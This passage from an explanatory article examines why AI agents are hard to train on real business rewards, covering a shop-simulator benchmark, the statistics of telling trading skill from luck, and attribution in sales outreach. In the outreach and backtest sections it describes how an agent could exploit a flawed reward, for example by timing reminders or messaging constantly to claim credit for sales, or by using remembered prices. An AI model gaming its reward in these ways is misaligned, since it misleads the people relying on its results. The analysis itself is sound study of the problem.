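| $2.50 | 50 | $75.00 | 40 | $60.00 |
| $3.00 | 40 | $80.00 | 20 | $40.00 |

An agent trained in this simulator learns to charge $3, which raises its simulated profit by a third but cuts its real profit by a third.

SMB Bench shows how much can depend on such an assumption. The team gave its untrained model two new rules, to cover all accounts from the first day and to hold no more stock than it could sell before the price had to come down. The average result improved by $10,616 in quarters where customers punished short deliveries, but fell by $9,346 in normal quarters. These averages come from only a few runs, but they suggest that the same advice can help or hurt a lot depending on how customers behave.

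Bansal and colleagues designed SMB Bench so that customers react in two-thirds of the tasks. They considered 42 candidate tasks and kept a delayed problem only if it measurably harmed a buyer who ignored it. This makes sense for a test of whether models notice delayed harm, but an agent trained on the same mix may learn to expect customers to retaliate more often than real ones do.

### Fitting the simulator and varying it

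One reply is to fit the simulator to real data. Bansal and colleagues based hourly demand on a public set of retail records, prices on US government reports and shelf lives on university guides. They also asked wholesalers how the work is done, but used no company's private records. They wrote the rules for how customers and suppliers behave in the difficult quarters themselves.

Data can correct a simulator's estimate of a variable's effect only if that variable has changed in the data. The kiosk has only ever charged one price, so its records can't show how sales would change at another. To find out, it would have to charge $2.50 for a few weeks, which is the kind of experiment on real customers that the simulator was meant to replace. The experiment would be small, though, because estimating how sales respond to price takes far fewer sales than training an agent from scratch.

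The developer can also train the agent in several simulators that disagree. Suppose half of the training uses customers who buy 20 fewer drinks per extra dollar, and half uses customers who buy 40 fewer. At a price of p dollars, average profit is

(p − 1) × (120 − 30p)

which is highest at $2.50. At that price the kiosk earns $75 from the first kind of customer and $60 from the second, so it does at least as well as it did at $2. The agent can also learn to find out which customers it has. If it sells 50 drinks in the first week, it can raise the price to $3, and if it sells 40, it can lower it to $2.25. But the real customers must resemble some of the simulated ones. If they would actually buy 60 fewer per dollar, charging $2.50 brings in only $45.

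Learning to adapt in this way seems difficult for current models. SMB Bench hides which version of a business the agent has received, so a good buyer should extend cover only when customers start to leave. None of the nine models clearly increased its cover more after day 14 in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones, although two already had almost full cover by then. The trained Qwen model kept its cover on in normal quarters too, as its instructions advised, and lost an average of $3,557 in them.

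The work by Anthropic and by Bansal and colleagues gives only indirect evidence so far that simulated training helps in a real business. Anthropic ran real shops but didn't train a model to run a shop, although it suggests reinforcement learning as a later possibility. Bansal and colleagues trained a model and tested it on a business it had not seen, but that business was also simulated. Its customers left according to the same rules as those in the training businesses, an advantage the model wouldn't have with a real wholesaler's customers.

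## Trading: how long it takes to tell skill from luck

A developer can train a trading agent on real results without simulating customers. Market prices are available at every moment, small orders barely move them, and profit, adjusted for risk, captures most of what the owner wants. The main remaining obstacle is noise, and we can estimate how long an agent must trade before its results distinguish skill from luck.

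### Years of data for one strategy

Investors usually score a trading record by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above what short-term government debt pays, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return (its volatility). A strategy that earns 8% a year more than government debt, with a volatility of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. An agent can't raise this score by borrowing money to double all its bets, because that doubles both the excess return and the volatility.

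The measured ratio is only an estimate of the true one. Over T years, luck gives the average annual return a standard error equal to the volatility divided by √T. The Sharpe ratio divides everything by the volatility, which leaves

standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio ≈ 1 ÷ √T

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derives more exact expressions under several assumptions about the returns, but the short version is close enough here. Researchers usually ask for a t-statistic of 2, meaning an estimate two standard errors away from zero. Luck alone gets that far about one time in 20. A strategy can expect to reach it after 4 ÷ (Sharpe ratio)² years:

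| True Sharpe ratio | Time to an expected t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | About 5 months |

A ratio of 1, sustained for years, would be very good. Even then, the measured t-statistic would have only a 50% chance of being above 2 after four years, since luck lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. For an 80% chance, the developer would need about eight years of results.

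Training also requires comparing versions of an agent, which is harder. If two versions have true Sharpe ratios of 1.0 and 1.2 and their returns are uncorrelated, it takes about 200 years to tell which is better. If they trade on the same days and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, much of the luck cancels out, but it still takes about 20 years.

Checking the account more often improves the estimate of volatility but not of the average return, because the average daily return over a year is just the year's total divided by the number of days. Making more independent bets does help to tell skill from luck, by the same square-root rule that applied to trades A and B. If the average profit on a trade is a twentieth of its standard deviation, an agent needs 1,600 trades to reach a t-statistic of 2. That takes 16 days at a hundred unrelated trades a day, and over 130 years at one a month.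 Fast trading is therefore the best case for learning from real profits, but language models are poorly suited to it because they take seconds or minutes to decide, while specialised programs trade within milliseconds.

### The best of a hundred

Developers rarely look at a single record. They try many prompts, models and versions and keep the one that did best. If 100 agents without any skill trade independently for a year, their measured Sharpe ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and some of them will look excellent. The best of N such agents is expected to show a ratio of about

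(1 ÷ √T) × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. For 100 agents and one year, this is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5.

| Skill-less agents tried | Best ratio after 1 year | Best ratio after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
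| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Anyone who saw only the winner of the hundred would calculate a t-statistic of 2.5 and conclude that it had skill.

Skill is even harder to tell from luck when an agent invents its own strategies, because it can run dozens of backtests before its operator sees a result. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) describes a system that records every strategy the model tries and raises the required Sharpe ratio as the number of attempts grows. A strategy written down in advance counts as one attempt, so it needs a much lower Sharpe ratio than the best strategy found by a search.

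GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 searched for strategies among 453 US shares and 39 exchange-traded funds, with up to 100 candidates per search. None of their strategies passed, but simply holding the market did. The models could still have found a real advantage, because the periods that Gencay held back for testing lasted four and nine years, and a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would probably have failed in either. Gencay calculates that confirming a moderate advantage takes decades of data or a large number of separate bets.

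### Seventeen days with real money

Public contests between models run for much less time than that. The best known is Alpha Arena, in which the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures from 18 October to 3 November 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, every two or three minutes each model received the same prompt with prices and technical indicators, but no news. It then chose whether to buy, sell short, hold or close a position, and how much to borrow. While the contest was still running, Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and that the models' rankings had varied between its trial runs.

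On 27 October, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had both doubled their money in a crypto trading contest between language models, but a week later most of the gains were gone. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Qwen finished $2,232 ahead and DeepSeek $489 ahead, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost $3,081, Grok 4 lost $4,531, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost $5,671 and GPT-5 lost $6,267. Coinlive's *China’s AI Bot Crushes American Built ChatGPT in Crypto Trading Contest* instead gives Qwen a gain of only $751 and every other model a loss. Protos' figures are more credible because they match the 22.3% gain that the organisers announced for Qwen, reported in Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*.

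Seventeen days is 0.047 years, so the annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 4.6. A model would have needed a true ratio above 9 for its results to be reliably distinguishable from luck. On average, the best of six traders without skill would show a ratio of about 6.

*Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) compares the contest's models with a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. In about 10% of simulations, the program did as well as the leading model had done by the middle of the contest. At that rate, six independent random traders would have a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of producing at least one such result, although the traders would not be fully independent because the coins rise and fall together. By the end of the contest, none of the models' results looked better than random.

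Nof1 then ran four two-week contests in which eight models traded US technology shares. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the combined portfolio lost about a third of its money. Coin tosses would give far more profitable results, even allowing for the connection between results from the same fortnight. Such losses are easier to explain than gains. In Nof1's early trial runs, fees had mattered more than anything else because the models traded too often for tiny profits. Under one prompt in the later contests, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Qwen placed 1,418. The cost of 1,000 unnecessary trades hardly depends on luck, so training on profits could teach an agent to trade less long before it taught it which shares to buy.

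Other contests show the same spread but do not establish which models are skilled. According to Bloomberg, the blog Flat Circle followed 11 contests and found that at least one model made a profit in each, but the median model did so in only two. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, ten models traded mainly currencies at live prices for six weeks in 2026. Their returns ranged from a 15.1% loss (DeepSeek) to a 9.9% gain (Qwen). Ten independent accounts with no skill and an annual volatility of 24%, which is not unusual when trading with borrowed money, would be expected to end about that far apart. The school says the results do not measure long-term ability.

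### Thousands of agents in the same market

Running more agents at once seems a good way to tell skill from luck sooner. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two large groups of agents that customers set up on platforms run by the researchers' own company. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days, and 16.2% finished in profit. Each trade cost 2.3%, so a coin had to rise nearly 5% between purchase and sale for the agent to break even. In the second, several hundred agents traded cryptocurrency futures, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over four days in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for ordinary traders on the same exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders.

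A sample this large gives a reliable picture of how the agents behave, but much less information about skill than 3,505 independent tests would. All the accounts in the first group ran on the same model, and 1,544 of them bought the same coin in one hour on 1 March. If the returns of 1,000 agents have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average is about as noisy as the average of three or four independent agents. The developer can remove the luck the agents share by comparing them with each other, but this doesn't help measure skill when they all make the same trade.

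### A strategy that usually wins

The square-root rule also assumes that the record contains a fair sample of good and bad luck. Some strategies, such as selling other investors insurance against a crash, make small, steady gains and occasionally lose a great deal.

Suppose a strategy gains 1% in 98% of months and loses 60% in the rest. Its average monthly return is

0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 60% = −0.22%

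so it loses about 2.6% a year on average. But the chance of twelve good months in a row is 0.98¹², or 78%, and twelve gains of 1% compound to 12.7%. After a year, about 78% of the agents that follow this strategy show a gain of nearly 13%. A developer who keeps the profitable agents keeps exactly these. Even after five years, 30% of them have never had a bad month.

Averaging over a very large number of independent agents would still reveal the loss, as the variance argument implies. But in a real market, a crash hits all the agents using the dangerous strategy at once. If they compete with cautious agents that earn a safe 3% a year, they get the higher reward in nearly four years out of five.

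The Sharpe ratio offers no protection, because a record of identical 1% gains has no volatility at all and its ratio is infinite. Slides by the quantitative investor Lopez de Prado (2017) point out that hedge funds' ratios are typically too high for this reason, and give a formula that allows for lopsided returns:

probability of skill = Φ( (SR − SR*) × √(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

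Here SR is the measured ratio per period, SR* is the ratio to beat, n is the number of periods, γ₃ is the skewness, which is negative when the large surprises are losses, and γ₄ is the kurtosis, which is high when extreme results are common. "Probability of skill" loosely means the confidence that the true ratio exceeds SR*. Rare large losses increase the denominator, which lowers the probability of skill. But the formula uses the skewness measured from the record, which doesn't reflect the risk of such losses if the record has no bad month.

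Barton and colleagues found a similar pattern among the agents trading futures. When a position bought with borrowed money loses too much value, the exchange liquidates it, meaning it closes the position by force. This happened to 205 of 6,400 positions, or 3.2%, but those accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing positions. Nearly two-thirds of the liquidations came from agents that chased rising prices and were set to trade most often, although these agents held only about 11% of the positions. About 1.4% of the remaining positions ended in liquidation, so an agent trained on a few dozen of them could easily have encountered no liquidations.

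The agents did not adjust to the danger either. Their typical position was five times the money behind it in both calm and volatile markets. Asking a model to state how far the price could fall before liquidation didn't help. Agents that stated this were liquidated in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% for those that didn't, apparently because the more aggressive agents were the ones that stated it.

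### Taking out the market

A large part of the luck in share trading comes from the market as a whole, and a developer can remove it. An exposure measures how strongly a portfolio moves with something else, such as the market or a common style of investing. Alpha is the part of the return that such exposures don't explain. To estimate it, an analyst fits the equation

return above the risk-free rate = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + noise

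The size factor is the return of small companies minus that of the market, the growth factor is the return of fast-growing companies minus that of the market, and momentum is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. If an agent has a market exposure of 0.5 and no other exposures, and the market returns 12% more than government debt, market exposure accounts for a gain of 6%. If the agent made 7%, its alpha is the remaining 1%.

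A November 2026 preprint with a single author applies this to language models. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, introduces rta-bench-1, a backtest in which an agent chooses among 56 large US companies every fifth trading day. It starts with $100,000, may hold up to ten shares, and trades at the next morning's price. The study covers 91 runs of six small and mid-size models, over a rising market, a falling one and a crash. These are the average returns in the runs that hid the companies' names and the dates:

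| | 2026, rising | 2022, falling | 2020, crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

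On the 2022 results alone, all six models seem to have beaten the market by a wide margin. They did so by keeping more than half of their money in cash, but doing the same in 2026 cost them money. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its lowest point, so they missed much of the recovery.

In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return (measured by the absolute size of its parts). None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic, positive or negative, was 1.79. This is weak evidence about skill, because the alpha of a one-year run has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so only an alpha of about 14% a year would have been significant. Detecting an alpha of 2% a year with this method would take about 52 years of trading. The average alpha over all runs is a more precise measure. It was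 −2.3% a year, with a 95% range from −4.7% to +0.1%, so these models as a group probably had no useful skill at choosing shares.

Results also vary by chance because the model samples its answers. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. A developer can reduce this noise by running the model again, but every run over 2022 faces the same market, so more runs don't show how the model would do in different conditions.

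Wang also scored individual decisions, which gives far more data than one return per year. For 9,101 purchases and sales, the study compared the share's return with the market's over the next five days, counting a sale as good if the share did worse. The average result was −0.10%, with a 95% range from −0.30% to +0.09%. Replacing each share with a random one from the same industry gave similar results. Even this test can miss a valuable skill, because an advantage of 0.2% every five days would be barely detectable but would add up to about 10% a year on money that is always invested.

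Wang's study is better evidence of how noisy trading results are as a training target than of how well an agent trained on them could perform. Wang tested general-purpose models without tools or private data, and trained none of them on trading results. The study covers only companies that are large today, so its older periods leave out companies that later shrank. It also leaves out smaller companies, whose prices may react to news more slowly.

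### Backtests that contain the future

Because 52 years is too long to wait, developers use past data instead, but this data may contain information that the agent could not have had at the time.

News is a common source of such errors. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports better results or a better outlook than expected, and bets against it after the opposite. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so they pair a headline from 16:05 with the closing price from 16:00 and trade at a price that the news had not yet affected. With this method, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) a trade on the 2026 data. When the backtest used each headline only after it was published and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 6.7 basis points a trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, which appeared to earn 103 basis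 points each when matched by date but lost 8.3 with the correct timing.

Averaging doesn't remove this error, because the error favours the same kind of trade every time. Statistical tests don't catch it either. Gencay deliberately added a strategy that used future prices, and it produced a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every test for lucky selection, because luck did not explain the result. Gencay's system therefore lets the model build strategies only from tools that cannot access later data. Telling the model not to use future data would not have the same effect, because the model could still access it.

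A developer can also check for leaks directly. Wang's software replaces the prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, replays the agent's recorded answers, and checks that everything the agent saw before that day stays the same. The original check missed three of four kinds of planted leak in the 2026 data because the agent didn't trade on the chosen days. After Wang moved the check to days when the agent traded, it caught all 48 planted leaks.

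No such check can find what the model remembers from its training. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements (1 would be a perfect ranking). For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero. Yet showing the agent the companies' names did not improve its forecasts, and across the models, the main effect of real names and dates was that agents held more shares. Training might teach the agent to profit from its memory. If the reward is profit in 2022, any use of remembered prices raises it, and the agent would learn a skill that is useless for trading in 2027.

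### Advantages that fade

Live results avoid both problems, but the market may change before there are enough of them. A trading advantage, or edge, tends to shrink once others know about it. If shares reliably rise the day after a certain kind of announcement, traders who notice will buy sooner, raising the price before slower traders buy.

With news this takes hours at most. For ten heavily covered companies in 2026, Wang found that shares beat the market by 0.40% in the direction of earnings news within about the first hour. What an agent could still earn by trading after that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A strategy that depends on a less obvious pattern may last for years, but that can still be too short. Suppose that an edge starts with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and halves every two years. After T years, its expected t-statistic is

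(1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λ × √T), with λ = 0.347

The t-statistic rises to 1.1 after about three and a half years and then falls, because the later results are mostly luck. The developer never gets convincing evidence of the edge, even though the strategy made money throughout. The t-statistic would reach 2 only if the edge took at least nearly seven years to halve.

Because trading edges fade, successful traders also have a reason to keep quiet. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, makes this argument in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, on his blog magis. Many practical techniques of professional funds never appear in print, so a model cannot learn them from public text, and the publicly known trading bots are crude by comparison. According to Bloomberg, he gave no example of a bot with a lasting edge, but he expects that the first people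 to build one will not announce it. Public contests may therefore understate what agents can do. This argument is plausible, but no published failure could count as evidence against it.

### The best evidence of skill so far

The most carefully measured sign of skill is small. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the tone of headlines that were already public, then compared the ratings with the shares' returns on the next day. The rank correlation was 0.021 (t-statistic 2.5), compared with 0.005 for a simple count of positive and negative words. The model seemed to read the news better than the word count did, but an investor who followed its ratings would have had to replace 82% of the top-rated shares every day, and trading costs of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have wiped out the whole gain.

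Models look better on narrower questions. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives them company filings and analysts' forecasts before earnings announcements. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT predicted the direction correctly 68% of the time, Bloomberg reports. This is the firm's own benchmark, and the result was the best of several. Companies beat forecasts more often than they miss them, so always predicting a beat would probably score well above 50%.

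*AlphaCrafter* (2026) tested an agent system of the same name with simulated money at a real brokerage, after the training data of all its models had ended. It reports that the system performed more consistently than others in both the backtest and the live phase, whereas older machine-learning methods did well in the backtest and much worse live. This is the right kind of test, but the system's developers ran it themselves, and consistent results over a short period fall far short of the years of evidence needed to tell skill from luck at a Sharpe ratio of 1.

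The clearest ability in Wang's experiments was following instructions. One sentence in the prompt told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or dangerous. With that sentence, it held less in shares in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and its portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. The effect on returns was too uncertain to measure. A developer can therefore find out within a handful of runs whether an agent keeps to a risk limit, and could reward it for doing so, but would need years to find out whether it picks good shares.

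## Customer outreach: whether the agent caused the sale

When a customer buys after an agent's email, no record shows whether they would have bought without it. In trading, by contrast, the price record shows what a different small trade would have earned.

When a customer buys after an agent has sent five emails, the company has two separate problems. Attribution means working out how much of the result the agent caused, and so whether the emails were worth sending. Credit assignment means working out which of the agent's steps produced the result, such as the first email, the answer to a question about delivery or the third reminder. A method can handle credit assignment well and still fail at attribution. If the customer had decided to buy before the first email, even carefully dividing the sale among the five emails would credit them with a sale they didn't cause.

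### Rewarding the last message

The counterfactual is what would have happened had the agent acted differently or not at all, and the incremental effect is the difference between the actual result and the counterfactual. For one person, the incremental effect of a message is

Y(1) − Y(0)

where Y(1) is 1 if she buys after receiving the message and 0 if she doesn't, and Y(0) is the same without the message. The company only ever sees one of the two, so it can estimate the effect only as an average over many people.

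A common shortcut is to credit the whole sale to the last message before the purchase. Suppose an agent can write to ready customers, who have been comparing prices on the company's website, and to undecided customers, who have only looked around.

| | Ready | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Buy without a message | 20% | 1% |
| Buy after a message | 21% | 4% |
| Sales credited per 1,000 messages | 210 | 40 |
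| Sales caused per 1,000 messages | 10 | 30 |

If the reward is credited sales, an agent that starts by choosing ready and undecided customers equally often gets an average update of 0.0425 in favour of ready customers. If the reward were the incremental effect, the average update would be 0.005 in favour of undecided customers. Rewarding credited sales therefore trains the agent in the wrong direction, with an average update more than eight times as large.

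The number of people who would have bought anyway depends on whom the agent chooses, so the resulting error does not average out as luck would. The agent also learns the wrong lesson quickly, because it needs fewer than 60 messages to establish, at two standard errors, that ready customers bring more credited sales. Establishing that undecided customers respond more to a message takes about 15,000 people, half of whom must receive no message.

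An agent can exploit the shortcut without sorting people into types. It can wait until someone adds a product to their basket and then send a reminder, or write so often that one of its messages is nearly always the last one before a purchase. This risk is much smaller if the agent chooses only the wording, as Meta's AdLlama does, because similar people then receive each version. But the prospecting agents from Salesforce and HubSpot also help choose whom to contact.

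### How many people a test needs

Comparing two styles of message fairly means assigning people to them at random and counting purchases. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who buy in the two groups, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a test of two equally good styles will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size if it exists. This takes about twice as many people as the two-standard-error rule used so far, which misses a real difference about half the time.

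| Improvement | People in each group | Time at 200 people a day |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases rise from 1.0% to 1.1% | 163,000 | 4.5 years |
| Replies rise from 5.0% to 5.5% | 31,000 | 10 months |
| Purchases rise from 1.0% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 11 weeks |

The times hold only if everyone who is going to buy does so immediately. A small company could therefore confirm a large improvement in sales, but not the 10% gains that usually add up to progress in training.

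Even testing whether outreach works at all can require a lot of people if sales are rare. Suppose one in 2,000 recipients buys, and half of those buyers would have bought without the email. To detect the email's effect, a company would have to email about 94,000 people and leave another 94,000 alone. The Salesforce agent sent 156,000 emails in three months, some of them follow-ups to people it had already emailed.

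### What advertisers learned from experiments

Advertisers have faced the same problem for longer and with far more data. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 randomised trials of online ads, on which large US retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million. In a typical retail campaign, the ads cost 14 cents per person and the retailer kept half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the ads had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. But sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot.

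With N people in each group, the expected t-statistic is

t = √(N/2) × (effect ÷ standard deviation)

which gives 3.3 for a million people in each group and only about 1 for 100,000. Ten of the 25 trials were large enough to tell reliably whether the ads had any effect. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

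The financial firms' campaigns most closely resemble sales outreach, because each person either opens an account or brings in nothing. The median campaign among these firms would have had to be 1,241 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from zero. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. A personal email may also have a much larger effect than a banner ad, which would make the effect easier to detect.

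Companies that don't run experiments usually compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't. Lewis and Rao show how misleading this can be with an ad that costs half a cent per viewer and earns $30 per additional buyer, so it pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. They calculate that if the ad reaches people whose chance of buying was already 10% higher, that difference is 600 times the ad's effect. The figure of 600 is right only if "10% higher" means ten percentage points, which would be a large difference. But if, without the ad, viewers would have bought 1.1% of the time and non-viewers 1.0%, the difference would still be six times the ad's effect.

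*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) measured the error on real campaigns. The researchers took 15 randomised trials at Facebook, where two of them worked, and tried to estimate each ad's effect without the control groups, by comparing users who had seen the ad with users who hadn't.

In one trial with 25.5 million users, a retailer advertised to some of them. Of those who saw the ad, 0.079% bought, compared with 0.025% of eligible users who didn't see it. That is 216% more (the paper prints 316%, apparently the ratio of the two rates instead of the increase). Based on the control group, 0.046% of the people who saw the ad would have bought anyway, so the true increase was about 73%. Crediting the ad with every purchase by someone who had seen it would have been wrong for nearly six purchases in ten.

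With detailed data on each user, some statistical methods came close to the right answer for that campaign. In another trial, the true increase was 2.4%, and the closest method estimated 1,306%. In a third trial, most methods underestimated the effect, so no standard correction would work for every campaign.

More data and newer methods have not solved this. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (*Close Enough?*, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and over 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes late in the buying process, such as purchases, the median increase was 5% in the randomised comparison, 24% with the better of two non-randomised methods and 64% with the other. They think the main obstacle is missing data, because Facebook chooses who sees an ad through a fast-changing auction and platforms usually don't keep the information that determined each choice. The methods did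 worse when a campaign targeted people who had already dealt with the advertiser, as the Salesforce agent sometimes does.

eBay provides the closest parallel to an agent that writes to people about to buy. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested the ads eBay buys on search engines, using experiments that varied them across media markets. Somebody who searches for a brand name and clicks on its ad was probably on the way to the site already, and can reach it through an ordinary search result if the ad isn't there. Ads on brand searches had no measurable short-term benefit. The returns from search ads in general were a fraction of what non-experimental methods suggested. An agent that received credit for such clicks would have bought more of them.

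### Trials of AI in selling

Recent randomised trials of AI in selling mostly do not test outreach. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, by Fang, Yuan and colleagues, reports experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which an online retail platform added generative AI to seven customer-facing processes. The effect on sales ranged from zero to 16.3%, depending on how much the AI added to what the platform already did. A later version, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), states that two of the researchers were consultants to the platform during the project and a third was its employee.

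*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a larger trial of an agent that talks to website visitors. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to no agent, a sales agent called Javo, or an agent that ran on a general-purpose frontier model. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo. Among "engaged visitors", Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than the other agent's (95% range 16.9% to 26.3%).

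The group without an agent makes this a better design than most, but the 21.6% does not show that Javo caused more sales. Visitors become "engaged" only after being assigned to an agent, and the two agents may engage different people. Suppose each agent has 10,000 visitors, of whom 200 would buy regardless. One agent engages 2,000 visitors, including 160 of the buyers, so its conversion rate is 8%. The other engages 1,000, including 120 of the buyers, so its rate is 12%. The second agent's rate is 50% higher, although neither agent has caused a sale. Comparing purchases among all visitors in each condition would avoid this problem.

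For cold outreach, vendors mostly publish reply rates. LeadHaste, which runs outreach campaigns, says on its blog that vendors quote rates of 5% to 10%, but that in its experience AI-only campaigns get 1% to 5%, about the same as well-run human ones. Naoma's *Do AI Sales Agents Actually Work?* (2026), a review by a company that sells AI product demonstrations, calls the evidence on cold outreach mixed and relies on vendors' own benchmarks. These reply rates cover only people who received a message, so without a control group they can't show how many of those people would have bought anyway.

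### Leaving some people out at random

The most reliable remedy is a holdout group. The agent first lists the people it wants to contact, and the company then randomly selects some of them not to receive the message. The steps have to happen in this order, because otherwise the agent could put the most promising people in the contacted group, and the two groups would not be comparable.

The company's other marketing should continue as usual for both groups. Facebook's system applies the same principle. When the campaign's ad would have appeared to a user in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up in the ad auction instead, so the user sees what she would have seen without the campaign.

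The company then has to compare everybody in the two groups, including recipients who never opened the email. People who open emails are more interested to begin with, and nobody knows which people in the holdout group would have opened it. In the Facebook trial of 25.5 million users, only 37% of users assigned to the campaign saw the ad. Gordon and colleagues therefore divided the difference between the whole groups, 0.012 percentage points, by 0.37 to get the effect on users who saw it.

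A holdout can also supply a reward for training. Suppose the agent chooses a person and a coin toss decides whether the message goes out. The agent then scores +2 if she buys after receiving it, −2 if she buys without it, and 0 if she doesn't buy. For a ready customer, the average reward is

½ × 21% × 2 − ½ × 20% × 2 = 1%

which is exactly the incremental effect. It may seem unfair to penalise the agent for a sale to someone it never wrote to, but the penalty is what removes the sales that would have happened anyway. If a share q of the chosen people receive the message, the general formula is

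reward = Y × (W − q) ÷ (q × (1 − q))

where Y is 1 for a purchase and W is 1 if the message went out.

This corrects the direction of the training but makes the reward much noisier. If the company withholds messages from only 10% of people, a purchase scores +1.1 after a message and −10 without one, so a few purchases in the holdout group can dominate a round of training. A 10% holdout also needs about 2.8 times as many people in total as an even split to reach the same precision.

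The company in the example loses 30 sales for every 1,000 undecided customers it puts in the holdout. Gordon and colleagues mention in *Close Enough?* that advertisers can face internal pressure to do without a control group so that a campaign reaches more people. A sales manager with a quarterly target would probably object to a holdout for the same reason.

### Predicting who will respond

A company can use the results of one holdout experiment to decide whom to contact later. An uplift model predicts the incremental effect for a person with characteristics x:

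uplift(x) = E[Y | message, x] − E[Y | no message, x]

The agent can then write to people with a high predicted uplift, or receive that uplift as its reward. In the example, the model would predict an uplift of 1% for ready customers and 3% for undecided ones.

Some companies now build such models from language models. *LCM-Promo* (2026) describes one that the food delivery company iFood uses to decide which lapsed customers in Brazil get which discounts. In a one-month randomised test, conversion was 1% higher and promotion costs were 6% lower than with iFood's previous system. Both systems offered promotions, so the test shows that the new model allocated them better but doesn't measure how many orders the promotions caused.

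Language models bring a particular risk because they can pick up hints in a text about who received the treatment. *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (Feng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem at the Chinese retailer JD.com. In outreach, a customer's file might include the note "asked about the price in Tuesday's email". A model trained on such files can learn that these customers buy more often, but the note exists only because somebody wrote to them. When the agent must decide whether to write to a new person, there is no such note, so the model predicts poorly.

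Feng and colleagues penalise the model during training when its internal description of a customer reveals whether that customer received the treatment. In a one-week test of JD.com's pricing policy, the number of items sold rose by 5.45% and their total value by 1.91%, so the average item brought in about 3% less. The test covered the whole policy, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

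An uplift model can't replace experiments. If it is trained on people whom salespeople chose to contact, it has the same problem as the non-experimental methods at Facebook. Even if the contacts were chosen at random, the model subtracts one uncertain estimate from another, so the result can be mostly noise. As with the surrogate index, an agent that searches for the highest predictions will often find the ones with the largest errors.

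### When several agents write to the same person

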